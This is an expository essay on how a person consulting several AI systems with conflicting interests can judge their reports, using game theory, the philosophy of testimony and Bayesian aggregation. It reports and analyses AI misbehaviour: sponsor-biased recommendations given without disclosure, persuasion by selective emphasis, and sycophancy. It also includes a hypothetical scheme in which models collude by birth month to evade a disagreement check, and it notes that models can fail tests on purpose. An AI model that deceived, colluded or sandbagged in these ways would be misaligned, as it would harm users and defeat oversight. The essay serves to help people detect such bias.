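# Learning the truth from several AI informants with differing interests

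## The problem of consulting informants who know more and want different things

People often have to act on the word of someone who knows more than they do and may want something different. A patient relies on a surgeon who earns a fee for operating, and a court hears experts paid by the two sides. Economists study such situations as strategic communication, and philosophers who study testimony ask when a hearer may reasonably believe what a speaker says. The same problem arises when people or institutions consult several AI systems that know more than they do about a question and may not share their aims.

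*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A doctor consults language models about a patient's treatment. Other things equal, each model favours the better treatment, but it also favours one company's drugs, perhaps because that company built the model or pays for it. In the simplest version, there are two drugs and two models. The maker of drug A sponsors model A, and the maker of drug B sponsors model B. The doctor must prescribe one drug based on the two models' reports and her own examination of the patient.

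The setting is close to current practice. Two-thirds of American physicians use language models in their clinical work, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. A model can also affect a prescription without the doctor consulting it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment in which patients took a chatbot's advice into their appointments. The share of visits that ended in a prescription was 4.5 percentage points lower for these patients than for the control group, where it was 88.8%.

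Microsoft already sells a product that consults several models at once. In March 2026 it added a mode called Council to Researcher, the research agent in its Copilot assistant. According to the company's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), Council puts one question to an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and each writes a complete report. A separate judge model then summarises where the two reports agree and where they diverge. A user who reads only the summary is also trusting the judge model.

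Some people check one model's answers against another's by hand. Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, had ten people in their twenties keep a diary of their model use for four days. When they needed reliable information, four of them asked a second model to check the first one's answer. One participant would paste Claude's answer into ChatGPT and ask what it thought, hoping to provoke a debate. The sample is tiny. The method is also weak, because the second model's answer is no longer independent once it has been given the first.

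### The terms, applied to the two drugs

The doctor is the *principal*, the less informed party who receives the reports and must form a belief or choose an action. The two models are her *informants*. The *state* is the unknown fact she wants to learn, which here is how much better drug A would work for this patient than drug B. We write d for this difference, measured in points on a health scale, so d = 8 means A is better by eight points and d = −8 means B is better by eight points.

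Before reading a report, the doctor holds a prior belief about the state, perhaps that the two drugs are equally likely to be better. After reading it, she updates to a posterior belief, and the size of the change depends on how much more likely the report is if it is true than if it is false. If model A names drug A in 90 of 100 cases where A is better, but also in 60 of 100 cases where B is better, its recommendation of A should raise her belief that A is better only from 50% to 60%.

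*Bias* is the gap between the action an informant wants the principal to take and the action that is best for the principal. The doctor wants to prescribe A whenever d is above zero. Suppose the sponsor's interest is worth five points to each model. Model A then favours drug A whenever d is above −5, while model B favours drug A only when d is above 5. The doctor and both models favour the same drug unless the two drugs are within five points of each other, in which case each model favours its own sponsor's drug. The two biases cancel, so the average of the models' interests matches the doctor's. This is a case of what Collina and colleagues call market alignment.

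When the action is a quantity, such as a dose, a single number can represent the AI system's bias. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) writes the state as θ, the action as a and the bias as b. The human's loss is (a − θ)², and the AI system's loss is (a − θ − b)², which is smallest at a = θ + b. If the best dose is 40 milligrams and b is 10, the system prefers a dose of 50. When the system's preferred action is taken, the human's loss is b², so doubling the bias quadruples the loss.

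An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the doctor consults only model A, which always names the better drug, and she always follows its advice. This is not an equilibrium, because when drug B is better by three points, the model can get the prescription it favours by naming drug A instead. If the model names drug A for every patient and the doctor ignores it, that is an equilibrium, but it gives her no useful information. She has no reason to heed a report that never varies, and the model gains nothing by varying a report she ignores. An equilibrium is a prediction about how behaviour can settle, and the outcome may be bad for the principal.

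### Why a report may be false

Suppose model A recommends drug A to a doctor when drug B is better. The model may have lacked the information, had it but favoured its sponsor, or agreed on its answer with model B beforehand. The doctor reads the same recommendation in each case, but the right response differs.

Ignorance is common even in good models. In the study reported by PPC Land, researchers from Stanford and Harvard tested 31 models on 100 real primary care cases. The best made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst made more than 40. Some ignorance comes from the text a model has processed. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a model may repeat a fabricated recommendation in a hospital discharge note as if it were standard care. The remedies are the same as for an honest but fallible adviser: better information, tests on cases with known answers, and a second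 opinion. A second opinion helps only to the extent that its errors have different causes, since informants that share sources or training tend to be wrong together (their *dependence*).

Giving a biased informant more information does not correct its bias, because it already has the information. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* with a flight-booking assistant. The operator's instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model give priority to certain sponsoring airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or an alternative that cost little more than half as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, both current at the end of 2025. The user would often not have known that a sponsor was involved. In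 a related test, GPT-5.1 did not disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Opus did not disclose it in 98%.

In a follow-up, *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on twelve models, ten of them with openly available weights, and then had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Across the ten open models, the average rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The request added no facts about the flights, and the models had been given both fares from the start, so the sponsored recommendations were not due to ignorance of the fares. Listing the fares side by side made the cheaper one hard to pass over. The doctor could not count on this method, because she can read a price for herself, but a table of expected benefits would consist of further reports from the same biased source.

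A biased informant can also mislead without saying anything false. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compares how models described sponsored and unsponsored books when instructed to persuade. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for the sponsored books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common for the sponsored books, while caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for the unsponsored ones. A doctor who checked every factual claim in a similar text about drugs would find few errors but could still choose the wrong drug. To guard against bias, she needs to know which way the informant leans so that she can discount for it, consult another informant who leans the other way, or change what the informant gains from misleading her.

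Informants can defeat the most natural of these defences by coordinating. Suppose the doctor orders a further test whenever the two models disagree, and the test sometimes shows that the patient needs neither drug. Disagreement now costs both sponsors sales. The models can protect their sponsors if they both name drug A for patients born in even months and drug B for the rest. The doctor sees rivals agree on every patient and has good reason to feel reassured. A check for favouritism would find nothing, since model A recommends its sponsor's drug only about half the time. Adding a third model would help if the problem were ignorance, but it makes matters worse if that model joins the arrangement. This is *collusion*, in which informants coordinate their reports at the principal's expense. The remedies are to keep the informants from communicating, remove the cues they could use to coordinate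 silently, or give one of them an incentive to break ranks.

### What stands behind a report

How much the doctor can rely on a report also depends on what kind of report it is. If model A writes only that drug A suits this patient better, it gives up nothing by sending the message, the message binds nobody, and the doctor cannot check it. Economists call this *cheap talk*. It can still convey a lot of information when the parties' interests are similar.

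Model A might instead point to a clinical trial that the doctor can look up. *Checkable evidence* is material that an informant can withhold but cannot fake, such as a genuine document or a machine-checked proof. The doctor can believe the trial she sees, but model A may have left out others. Bergemann and colleagues assume a similar asymmetry in what AI systems can do, where a system can fail a test on purpose to seem less capable but cannot pass a test that is beyond it.

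*Commitment* means that an informant chooses how it will answer before it is asked. A provider does this when it deploys a model, because it fixes how the model will answer before a particular patient arrives. Collina and colleagues likewise assume that each provider commits to a rule for continuing any conversation, and that the user knows these rules and responds as well as she can. The doctor then doesn't need to guess whether model A is misleading her today. She can check how its recommendations turned out for the last thousand patients, and a provider that expects this check has to take it into account when choosing its policy. Providers do update their models, so each commitment lasts only until the next version.

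Other arrangements reward informants for the report itself. In *debate*, informants argue against each other and gain when a judge sides with them. *Peer prediction* scores an informant by how well its report helps to predict the others' reports, so it needs no judge or answer key. As Bergemann and colleagues point out, a larger training reward for an AI system need not cost any money, so these schemes can use stronger incentives than any employer could afford to offer people.

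One answer can belong to several of these kinds at once. For example, when a deployed model cites a trial in its answer, the model is following a fixed policy, its prose is cheap talk, and the trial is evidence.

### Where an AI system's interests come from

The most obvious source of differing interests is the provider's revenue. Maier and colleagues report that Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Governments may also have their own aims. *DeepSeek for healthcare* warns that state-aligned models may give recommendations that favour systems over individual patients.

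Interests can also arise without anybody intending them. Collina and colleagues suggest thinking of training as a random draw. Developers try to match a model's interests to the user's and may succeed on average, but any single model's interests can still differ widely from the user's. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, may have found a bias of this sort. They asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products, without paying for any product to be favoured. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. This preference disappeared once a competitor's rating was less than a tenth of a star higher. It is debatable whether the preference counts as bias at all, since a model might treat a famous name as weak evidence of quality, in which case any fault lies in its beliefs.

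Another source of bias is the tendency to please whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) examines it in questions about cancer. This bias is awkward for the doctor because it has no fixed direction. If she reveals that she favours drug A, both models may recommend A, including the one whose sponsor makes drug B, and their agreement would then reflect her own opinion.

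Bergemann and colleagues offer three readings of what it means for a model to have an interest. On a literal reading, a system's preferences are whatever its training reinforced. On a metaphorical reading, they are a compact description of stable choices. If a system chooses consistently enough, an observer can represent it as if it were maximising some quantity, without claiming anything about what goes on inside it. On a normative reading, preferences are a benchmark for coherent agency. Systems competing in markets should come to meet this benchmark, because incoherent ones would lose money to the rest.

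The metaphorical reading assumes the least about the doctor, and it is enough for most of the theory. But it requires choices to be stable, and the evidence for that is mixed. Wu and colleagues drew the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so the models' preference for a particular airline came from the operator's instructions and changed with them. The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1% on average) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). Maier and colleagues later measured a rate of 45% for GPT-4o where the original results implied about 71%, and they think this is most likely because OpenAI had changed the model behind the name. An AI system's interest is therefore best understood as the interest of a particular version under particular instructions.

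Often the principal does not know the system's bias, b. Bergemann and colleagues model this by giving the human a probability distribution over b. They call its average the system's mean alignment and use its spread to measure interpretability, meaning how well the human understands what training has produced. The spread matters as much as the average. Suppose one system is certain to be biased 10 milligrams upwards, and another is equally likely to be biased 10 upwards or 10 downwards. If the system chooses the dose, the expected loss is 100 in both cases, although the second system is unbiased on average. If the systems only recommend a dose, and don't anticipate any correction, the doctor can subtract 10 from the first system's figure and be exactly right, but with the second she does not know whether to add or subtract.

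## Whom to believe when informants conflict

Suppose two AI models recommend different drugs, and a doctor does not know enough to choose between them. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Modern philosophers approach the problem through the theory of testimony.

### Trust by default or trust for reasons

Almost everyone in this literature agrees that people learn from what others tell them. *Testimony* (Gelfert 2018) quotes David Hume's remark that reasoning from testimony is "even necessary to human life" to show how much the two sides share. They disagree about what the hearer must contribute.

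Reductionists hold that testimony has no authority of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism as the view that other sources of belief, together with familiar forms of inference such as induction, can justify relying on testimony. Hume argued in "Of Miracles" (1748) that we believe witnesses because we have observed that their reports usually match the facts. He advised suspicion when witnesses contradict each other or have an interest in what they affirm. But nobody has personally checked more than a tiny share of the reports they rely on. In "Against Gullibility" (1994), Elizabeth Fricker therefore requires only that a hearer have grounds for trusting this speaker on this occasion, not that she show testimony in general to be reliable. The hearer gets those grounds by watching for signs of insincerity or incompetence.

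Non-reductionists think that hearers may trust by default. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people have a natural disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear. The disposition to believe is strongest in children, and experience later restrains it. C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that the evidence a reductionist would use to justify trusting testimony already depends on testimony. Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993), quoted in Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), entitles a person to accept anything intelligible that "is presented as true", unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge insists that this entitlement does not rest on experience.

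*Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* distinguishes reductionists, who think a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, from non-reductionists, who require only that the hearer have no undefeated reasons for doubt. Critics usually charge non-reductionists with gullibility. Small children are a problem for reductionists, because they learn from their parents before they seem able to have reasons for thinking them reliable. Goldman is not convinced, because a toddler can see the cat, see that the speaker also sees it, and so gather evidence that people talk about what they know.

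Jennifer Lackey argues in *Learning from Words* (2008) that to gain knowledge from what a speaker says, the statement must be reliable and the hearer must have positive reasons for accepting it. In one of her cases, a man finds a diary that an alien has dropped, apparently written in English, and believes what he reads. He has no reason to doubt it, but he also has no idea whether these aliens keep honest diaries or use English words as we do, so his belief seems unreasonable. In another, a man rightly trusts a friend who vouches for somebody who is unreliable. The man has been careful, but he still gains no knowledge from that person's word. Users of AI systems can easily end up in the same position, since a good reputation can make it reasonable to trust a model whose answers on the question at hand are poor.

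### Whether an AI system can testify at all

Burge's wording leaves open who must do the presenting, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) treat assertion as an act for which the speaker is answerable. On their view, if machines cannot be responsible for what they do, they cannot vouch for their outputs, and a person must take responsibility for those outputs before they can justify a belief.

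*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how models learn. It argues that a model trained on text inherits what people have testified but doesn't itself count as a testifier, and that this inherited testimony supports belief only where people's corrections to the record survived selection and training. The paper also discusses Ruyant (2026), who treats a chatbot's outputs as props in a game of make-believe. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that the mechanism behind a model's output is a form of judgment, even when the output looks just like a person's.

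On the other side, Cummins (2026) argues in *Can Machines Testify?* that the human-centred conditions in existing definitions reflect intuitive bias and that testimony does not require them. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* also defends a notion of "technological testimony" that does not start from human speakers. A master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, takes a middle position. It proposes modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as scientists reason with analogies they know to be imperfect, and so leaves open whether the systems really testify.

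Whether a model's output counts as testimony matters less to the doctor than one might expect. If it is not testimony, she has no default entitlement to believe it and must treat it like an instrument reading, which deserves belief when there is evidence that the instrument works. Reductionists about testimony already require that kind of evidence. The as-if approach probably suits her problem best, because a model under a sponsor's instructions, unlike a thermometer, can behave as though it favoured the sponsor.

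### Goldman's novice and two experts

Default trust does not help when informants conflict. Goldman points out that a hearer may start out entitled to believe each of two speakers, but she cannot end up entitled to believe both when they contradict each other. Whom she should believe then depends on what she can find out about them. Goldman's novice has no opinions in the field, or none that she would rely on, and she lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she must decide. The doctor is better off because she has examined the patient, but she may be close to a novice on how two new drugs compare.

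The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman answers that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have her own reasons to think the expert has good ones. He looks for the novice's reasons in the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and proposes abandoning the problem of how novices should choose between experts.

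### Arguments

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice cannot tell whether it is true and *exoteric* if she can. Most of the important premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the novice also struggles to judge how well they support the conclusion. She will therefore seldom have what Goldman calls direct justification, which is believing the conclusion because she sees that the premises are true and support it.

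A novice may still get indirect justification from how the experts' exchange goes. If one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never replies, she can infer that the first probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a sign of mastery, but warns that well-coached witnesses give them too. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom he cites, thinks demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it.

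Most of this fails with AI informants. A model can explain every technical term to the doctor so that she understands a claim, but she still cannot check it. She can learn nothing from speed and polish, because current models produce fluent prose in seconds whether or not they are right. Models will rarely leave a point unanswered, since they can produce something that looks like a rebuttal to almost anything, and telling a good rebuttal from a bad one again takes expertise. Goldman also infers greater expertise from better performance, and truth from greater expertise. The second step assumes that the expert is sincere, but a more capable model could win the exchange while arguing for the worse drug. Experiments on debate have tested whether people judge better after hearing rival AI systems argue.

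### Agreement, and followers who add nothing

The novice could simply count heads. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Every follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a thousand of them add nothing to his word. The proof uses likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The weight of their joint belief is

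If informants X and Y both believe a claim H, the strength of their combined evidence for H is [P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]. The first factor is how many times more likely X is to believe H if H is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X already believes H.

The left-hand bracket is the weight of X's opinion alone. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 1, so that bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The bracket also equals 1 if Y follows X 80% of the time both when H is true and when H is false. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector* of X. Y's agreement carries weight only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. This could be because Y ran a separate experiment, or because Y listened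 to X's reasons and looked for flaws that X had not considered.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may presume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field so often absorb the views of the same third parties. His objection applies at least as strongly to language models, which are trained on overlapping text. It also means that a modest majority is weak evidence, since a smaller group can provide stronger evidence than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

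David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), argues that dependent opinions can add weight. As Alves and Posselt present his argument in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, followers often choose whom to follow. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be poor forecasters but good judges of forecasters, an ability Coady calls *meta-expertise*. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive in the case of climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their conclusion from a few colleagues, their choice of whom to believe would be evidence, because they know who is competent in their field.

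A calculation shows why Coady has a point. Suppose the doctor thinks a model is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). If she had no view on which drug was better, its recommendation should leave her 70% confident. A colleague knows nothing about the drugs but has watched the model at work, and he adopts the advice of good models 80% of the time and of worthless ones 20%. If he adopts this model's advice, her confidence should rise to 82%. This is consistent with Goldman's formula, because the colleague is more likely to follow the model when it is right (good models are right more often), so the right-hand bracket is greater than 1. Coady's argument seems to show that few real followers are as undiscriminating as the guru's.

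Lackey (2013) holds that an *autonomous* follower's agreement with a source adds support even if her belief rests entirely on that source. Such a follower assesses the source's reliability, stays alert to contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already believes. A follower who merely parrots the source adds nothing, but Lackey thinks this is because such a person is irrational and so not a peer of the experts. Lackey therefore sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

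In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett replies with a case in which everybody is competent. One person judges a chicken's sex from its head movements and says it is female. Millions of others go by its strut and say it is male. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, even though none of the millions copied anybody. Barnett argues that the millions count as one informant because the onlooker could have known in advance that, given one of their verdicts, the rest would match it. On this account, Lackey's careful follower does add support, provided the onlooker could not be sure beforehand that she would agree.

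Barnett's test looks like the most useful of these for AI informants, because models can agree predictably without any contact. Five copies of one model, run separately on the doctor's question, are much like the millions of strut-watchers. Barnett also describes a student who surveys three friends and adopts the majority answer. She may be the most reliable of the four, but her answer adds nothing for anyone who has already seen the other three. The same is true of a model that reports the majority view of three others. Some models also appear to have little meta-expertise, as Mount Sinai's example of the fabricated recommendation suggests.

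### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because certifying bodies pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the certifiers consider fundamental. A degree is therefore only as reliable as its field. He cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health profession, in which Dawes doubted the expertise behind the profession's many credentials.

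A language model's closest equivalent to a diploma is a score on a benchmark or professional examination. A high score is good evidence of competence, as long as the questions and answers were not in the training data. But the doctor cannot use it to determine whose interests the model serves, and the two drug models might have identical scores.

Evidence about interests can fill that gap. If a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other, and nothing else to go on, Goldman says she should trust the unbiased one more. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may choose to fund analyses of the drugs that look most promising.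 But a reader who knew only that a drug company had sponsored an analysis would still have good reason to discount a favourable conclusion.

This kind of evidence cannot help a novice choose between two experts who are equally compromised, such as the models that the makers of drug A and drug B sponsor. It also doesn't help much when a whole field leans the same way, because the novice then has no unbiased expert for comparison. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to think when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody can tell which of them are, and suspects that this is our usual situation.

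Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a novice to learn, but an AI informant's interests are often among the hardest, as the undisclosed sponsorships in Wu and colleagues' flight-booking test showed. Asking the model outright may not help. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced models' standard denial of consciousness to the small, curated set of example dialogues used late in training. The denial was almost absent from the far larger body of text that the models learned from first. For Šekrst, a self-report is evidence only if, roughly, its words refer to the thing they are meant to describe and that thing helps to cause them. The same test should apply to a model's denial that it favours a sponsor, because a provider could train a model to give that denial whatever its actual leanings.

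### Track records

Goldman thinks that past performance may be the novice's best evidence. Marking an expert's old answers seems to require the expertise the novice lacks, but Goldman replies that a statement can be esoteric at one time, so that only experts can judge it, and exoteric later. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. A patient cannot say which of thousands of medicines would cure him, but he can tell whether the one his doctor picked worked. With so many possible answers, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others or train them, which Goldman hopes will restore some value to credentials and to the number of experts who agree.

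Track records are easier to obtain for AI systems than for people. A juror cannot test an expert witness, but a hospital can test both models on a thousand of last year's cases and compare their answers with what happened. The comparison is imperfect because the hospital knows only how each patient did on the drug they received.

The record also covers only one version of a model. Goldman's inference from a proven teacher to a competent trainee is risky when a provider can change the model behind a name without notice.

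A harder problem is that a track record covers only questions whose answers eventually become known. A model could predict very accurately which patients will recover within a month and still favour its sponsor on side effects that take twenty years to appear. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers can reward accuracy only where they can check it, so training may remove a bias from the checkable answers and leave it in the others. For those other questions, a good record shows that the model is competent, but the doctor still needs some other reason to think it is candid.

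## Combining reports by reliability, bias and shared sources

A track record shows the doctor how often each model has been right. Bayes' rule turns that figure into a degree of belief, and the rule is simplest in odds. If she gives drug A a 75% chance of being better, her odds on A are 3 to 1, or 3. After a report,

new odds on A = old odds on A × likelihood ratio of the report.

A doctor asks three models whether drug A or drug B is better. Each model is right 80% of the time, whichever drug is better. A model is therefore four times as likely to recommend A if A is better as it is if B is better, so its recommendation of A has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If all three recommend A and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A doctor who began at even odds should now be 64/65, or about 98.5%, confident that A is better.

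Multiplying the ratios requires only that the models' answers be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know which drug is better, one model's answer gives us no more information about another's. Good informants can meet this condition and still tend to agree, because they all tend to be right. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) defends this as the sense of independence that matters for witnesses.

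### One source behind several reports

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all three models repeat one source, which is right 80% of the time. If A is better, the probability that all three recommend it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656. If B is better, that probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104. The ratio falls from 64 to about 6.3, and the doctor's confidence falls from 98.5% to 86%.

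Adding more models does not help. When ten agree, the ratio is only about 4.5, because ten matching answers raise the probability of a common source from 50% to 90%, and a common source gives a ratio of 4 however many models repeat it. If nine models recommend A and one recommends B, they cannot all be repeating one source, so the doctor can treat them as independent. One vote for A cancels the dissent, and the remaining eight give a ratio of 4⁸, or 65,536. Real dependence is rarely all or nothing, so this example exaggerates the contrast, but some disagreement can make a majority more convincing.

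Even a remote chance of a shared failure can limit how much unanimous reports prove. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) modelled police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They added a small chance that the line-up is biased, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from even odds to 95%. If only one in ten thousand is biased, confidence is highest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues see the same logic in a rule of ancient Jewish law that freed a defendant if the judges condemned him unanimously.

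### Reports against interest

The models so far have been equally accurate whichever drug is better, but a sponsored model is not. Suppose model A recommends drug A with probability 0.95 when A is better and 0.60 when B is better. Its recommendation of A has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the doctor's confidence in A from 50% to 61%. When it recommends B, the ratio in B's favour is 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8, and she should be 89% confident in B. A recommendation against the sponsor's interest counts for more because the model rarely makes one by mistake.

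If model B has the mirror-image bias and the two models err independently, the doctor can combine their recommendations. When both recommend A, the ratio is 1.6 × 8, or about 12.7, and her confidence reaches 93%. When each recommends its own sponsor's drug, which happens 57% of the time, the ratios cancel and her confidence stays at its starting level. Nearly everything she learns from the pair comes from the 41% of cases in which they agree.

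If model A were equally likely to favour either drug and she could not tell which, any recommendation from it would have a ratio of about 2.1. She would then give too much credit to its reports that serve its sponsor and too little to those that do not, so disclosing the sponsor is useful even if it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

The effect is larger when there are many possible answers. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, imagines a woman who must announce the winner of a fair 100-ticket lottery. Her brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened her, but she has scruples and could be prosecuted for lying. McGrew supposes that she tells the truth 85% of the time if ticket 1 wins and 75% of the time otherwise. When another ticket has won, 40% of her false announcements name ticket 1. If she announces ticket 1, the probability that it won rises from 1% to only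 about 8%. If she announces ticket 2, the probability that it won rises from 1% to about 83%.

Her announcement of ticket 1 also lowers the probability that she told the truth this time from 75% to 8%. So a report can make its content more likely while making the speaker look less honest.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Many people would skip the ratios and go with the majority. The classic argument for this is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter is independently right with the same probability p, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the number of voters and approaches 1. With p = 0.8, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of eleven 98.8%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's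 *Jury Theorems* (2021) sketches the proof that the probability approaches 1. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles close to p, which is more than half.

Independence is again the weak point, since voters who share evidence or methods can err together even if they never communicate. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on the network of causes behind the opinions.

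Suppose the published trials point towards the better drug on seven questions out of eight. Each model is right 90% of the time on those questions and 10% of the time on the others, which makes it right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three models is then right 85.4% of the time, compared with 89.6% if their errors were independent. Adding more models cannot raise the figure above 87.5%, which is how often the trials point the right way.

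Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a general theorem of this kind. It assumes that voters are independent once we hold fixed the facts that influence them all, and that, for any given strength of influence, those facts are at least as likely to help voters as to mislead them. Larger groups then do better, but their accuracy rises only towards the probability that the facts favour the truth, plus half the probability that the facts are neutral.

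The same entry explains why Condorcet's original assumptions are hard to defend. To make the models' errors independent, we have to hold fixed everything the models share, including whether the trials are misleading. But then, in some cases, each model is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding models makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong drug.

Majority voting also wastes information when informants differ in ability. If one model is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and all three are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The doctor would do better to follow the best model alone. The odds calculation favors the best model's answer without a special rule, because that model's ratio of 9 outweighs the other two's combined 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

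### Agreement among witnesses of unknown reliability

The doctor may have no track record for either model, and philosophers have disagreed about whether agreement among sources can take its place. Laurence BonJour thought that if enough independent witnesses told the same story, the best explanation would eventually be that they were telling the truth, even if none of them was credible alone. C. I. Lewis had argued earlier that each witness needs at least a little credibility to begin with.

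Olsson proved Lewis's claim that if two reports are conditionally independent and neither alone changes the probability of what it reports, the two together do not change it either. When the witnesses say the same thing, this follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, because each report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and 1 × 1 = 1. Lewis also claimed that nobody needs to know how credible the witnesses are, provided that their credibility is above zero and their agreement is extensive. Olsson rejects this, because the less reliable the witnesses are, the more agreement it takes to reach the same confidence.

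*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that impossibility results of this kind do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. But two AI models may agree on such a detail only because both learned it from the same page.

Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) treats the case where we are unsure whether a witness is reliable, rather than sure that the witness is worthless. In their model, as McGrew describes it, a witness is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. If each of the doctor's models has a 20% chance of being reliable and there are two drugs to choose from, one recommendation raises her confidence in the recommended drug from 50% to 60%, and a second model's agreement raises it to 69%. With a hundred equally promising drugs, one recommendation raises a drug's chance of being best from 1% to only 21%, but a second model independently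 naming the same drug raises it to 87%. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too odd not to be true" reasoning, because two models answering at random would hardly ever pick the same drug. The agreement also raises the chance that each model is reliable from 20% to 84%.

McGrew objects that imperfect witnesses seldom answer at random. They misremember, or they lie in a particular direction. This objection is serious for language models. Suppose an unreliable model names one famous brand half the time, much as the models in Chu and Hou's skincare test favoured well-known names. If two models choose that brand from a hundred drugs, the chance that it is the best is about 2%. Agreement on a specific answer is strong evidence only when it is an answer the models would be unlikely to give when unreliable.

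Informants may also report different facts that fit together. One model might tell the doctor that drug A works quickly, another that it spares the kidneys and a third that it suits older patients. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no way of ranking sets of reports by how well they fit together can guarantee that the higher-ranked set deserves more belief. This holds even when the witnesses are equally reliable and the stories were equally probable beforehand.

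Their proof uses two stories of three claims each. Both stories have a 5% prior chance of being entirely true, but they differ in how they are likely to go wrong:

| Number of false claims | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 10% | 70% |
| Three | 55% | 5% |

If each report has a likelihood ratio of 10, the second story is more probable, at 65% against 61%. If each has a ratio of 2, the first is more probable, at 17% against 15%. Strong witnesses seldom report even one falsehood, so two are unlikely enough that the second story's 70% hardly matters. With weak witnesses, two false claims are still quite possible. The doctor therefore needs to know roughly how reliable her informants are before she can say which story is more probable. She also cannot always infer from a coherent story that her informants are reliable. Schubert (2012),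 in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, proved that no measure of coherence supports that inference in general.

### Averaging probabilities

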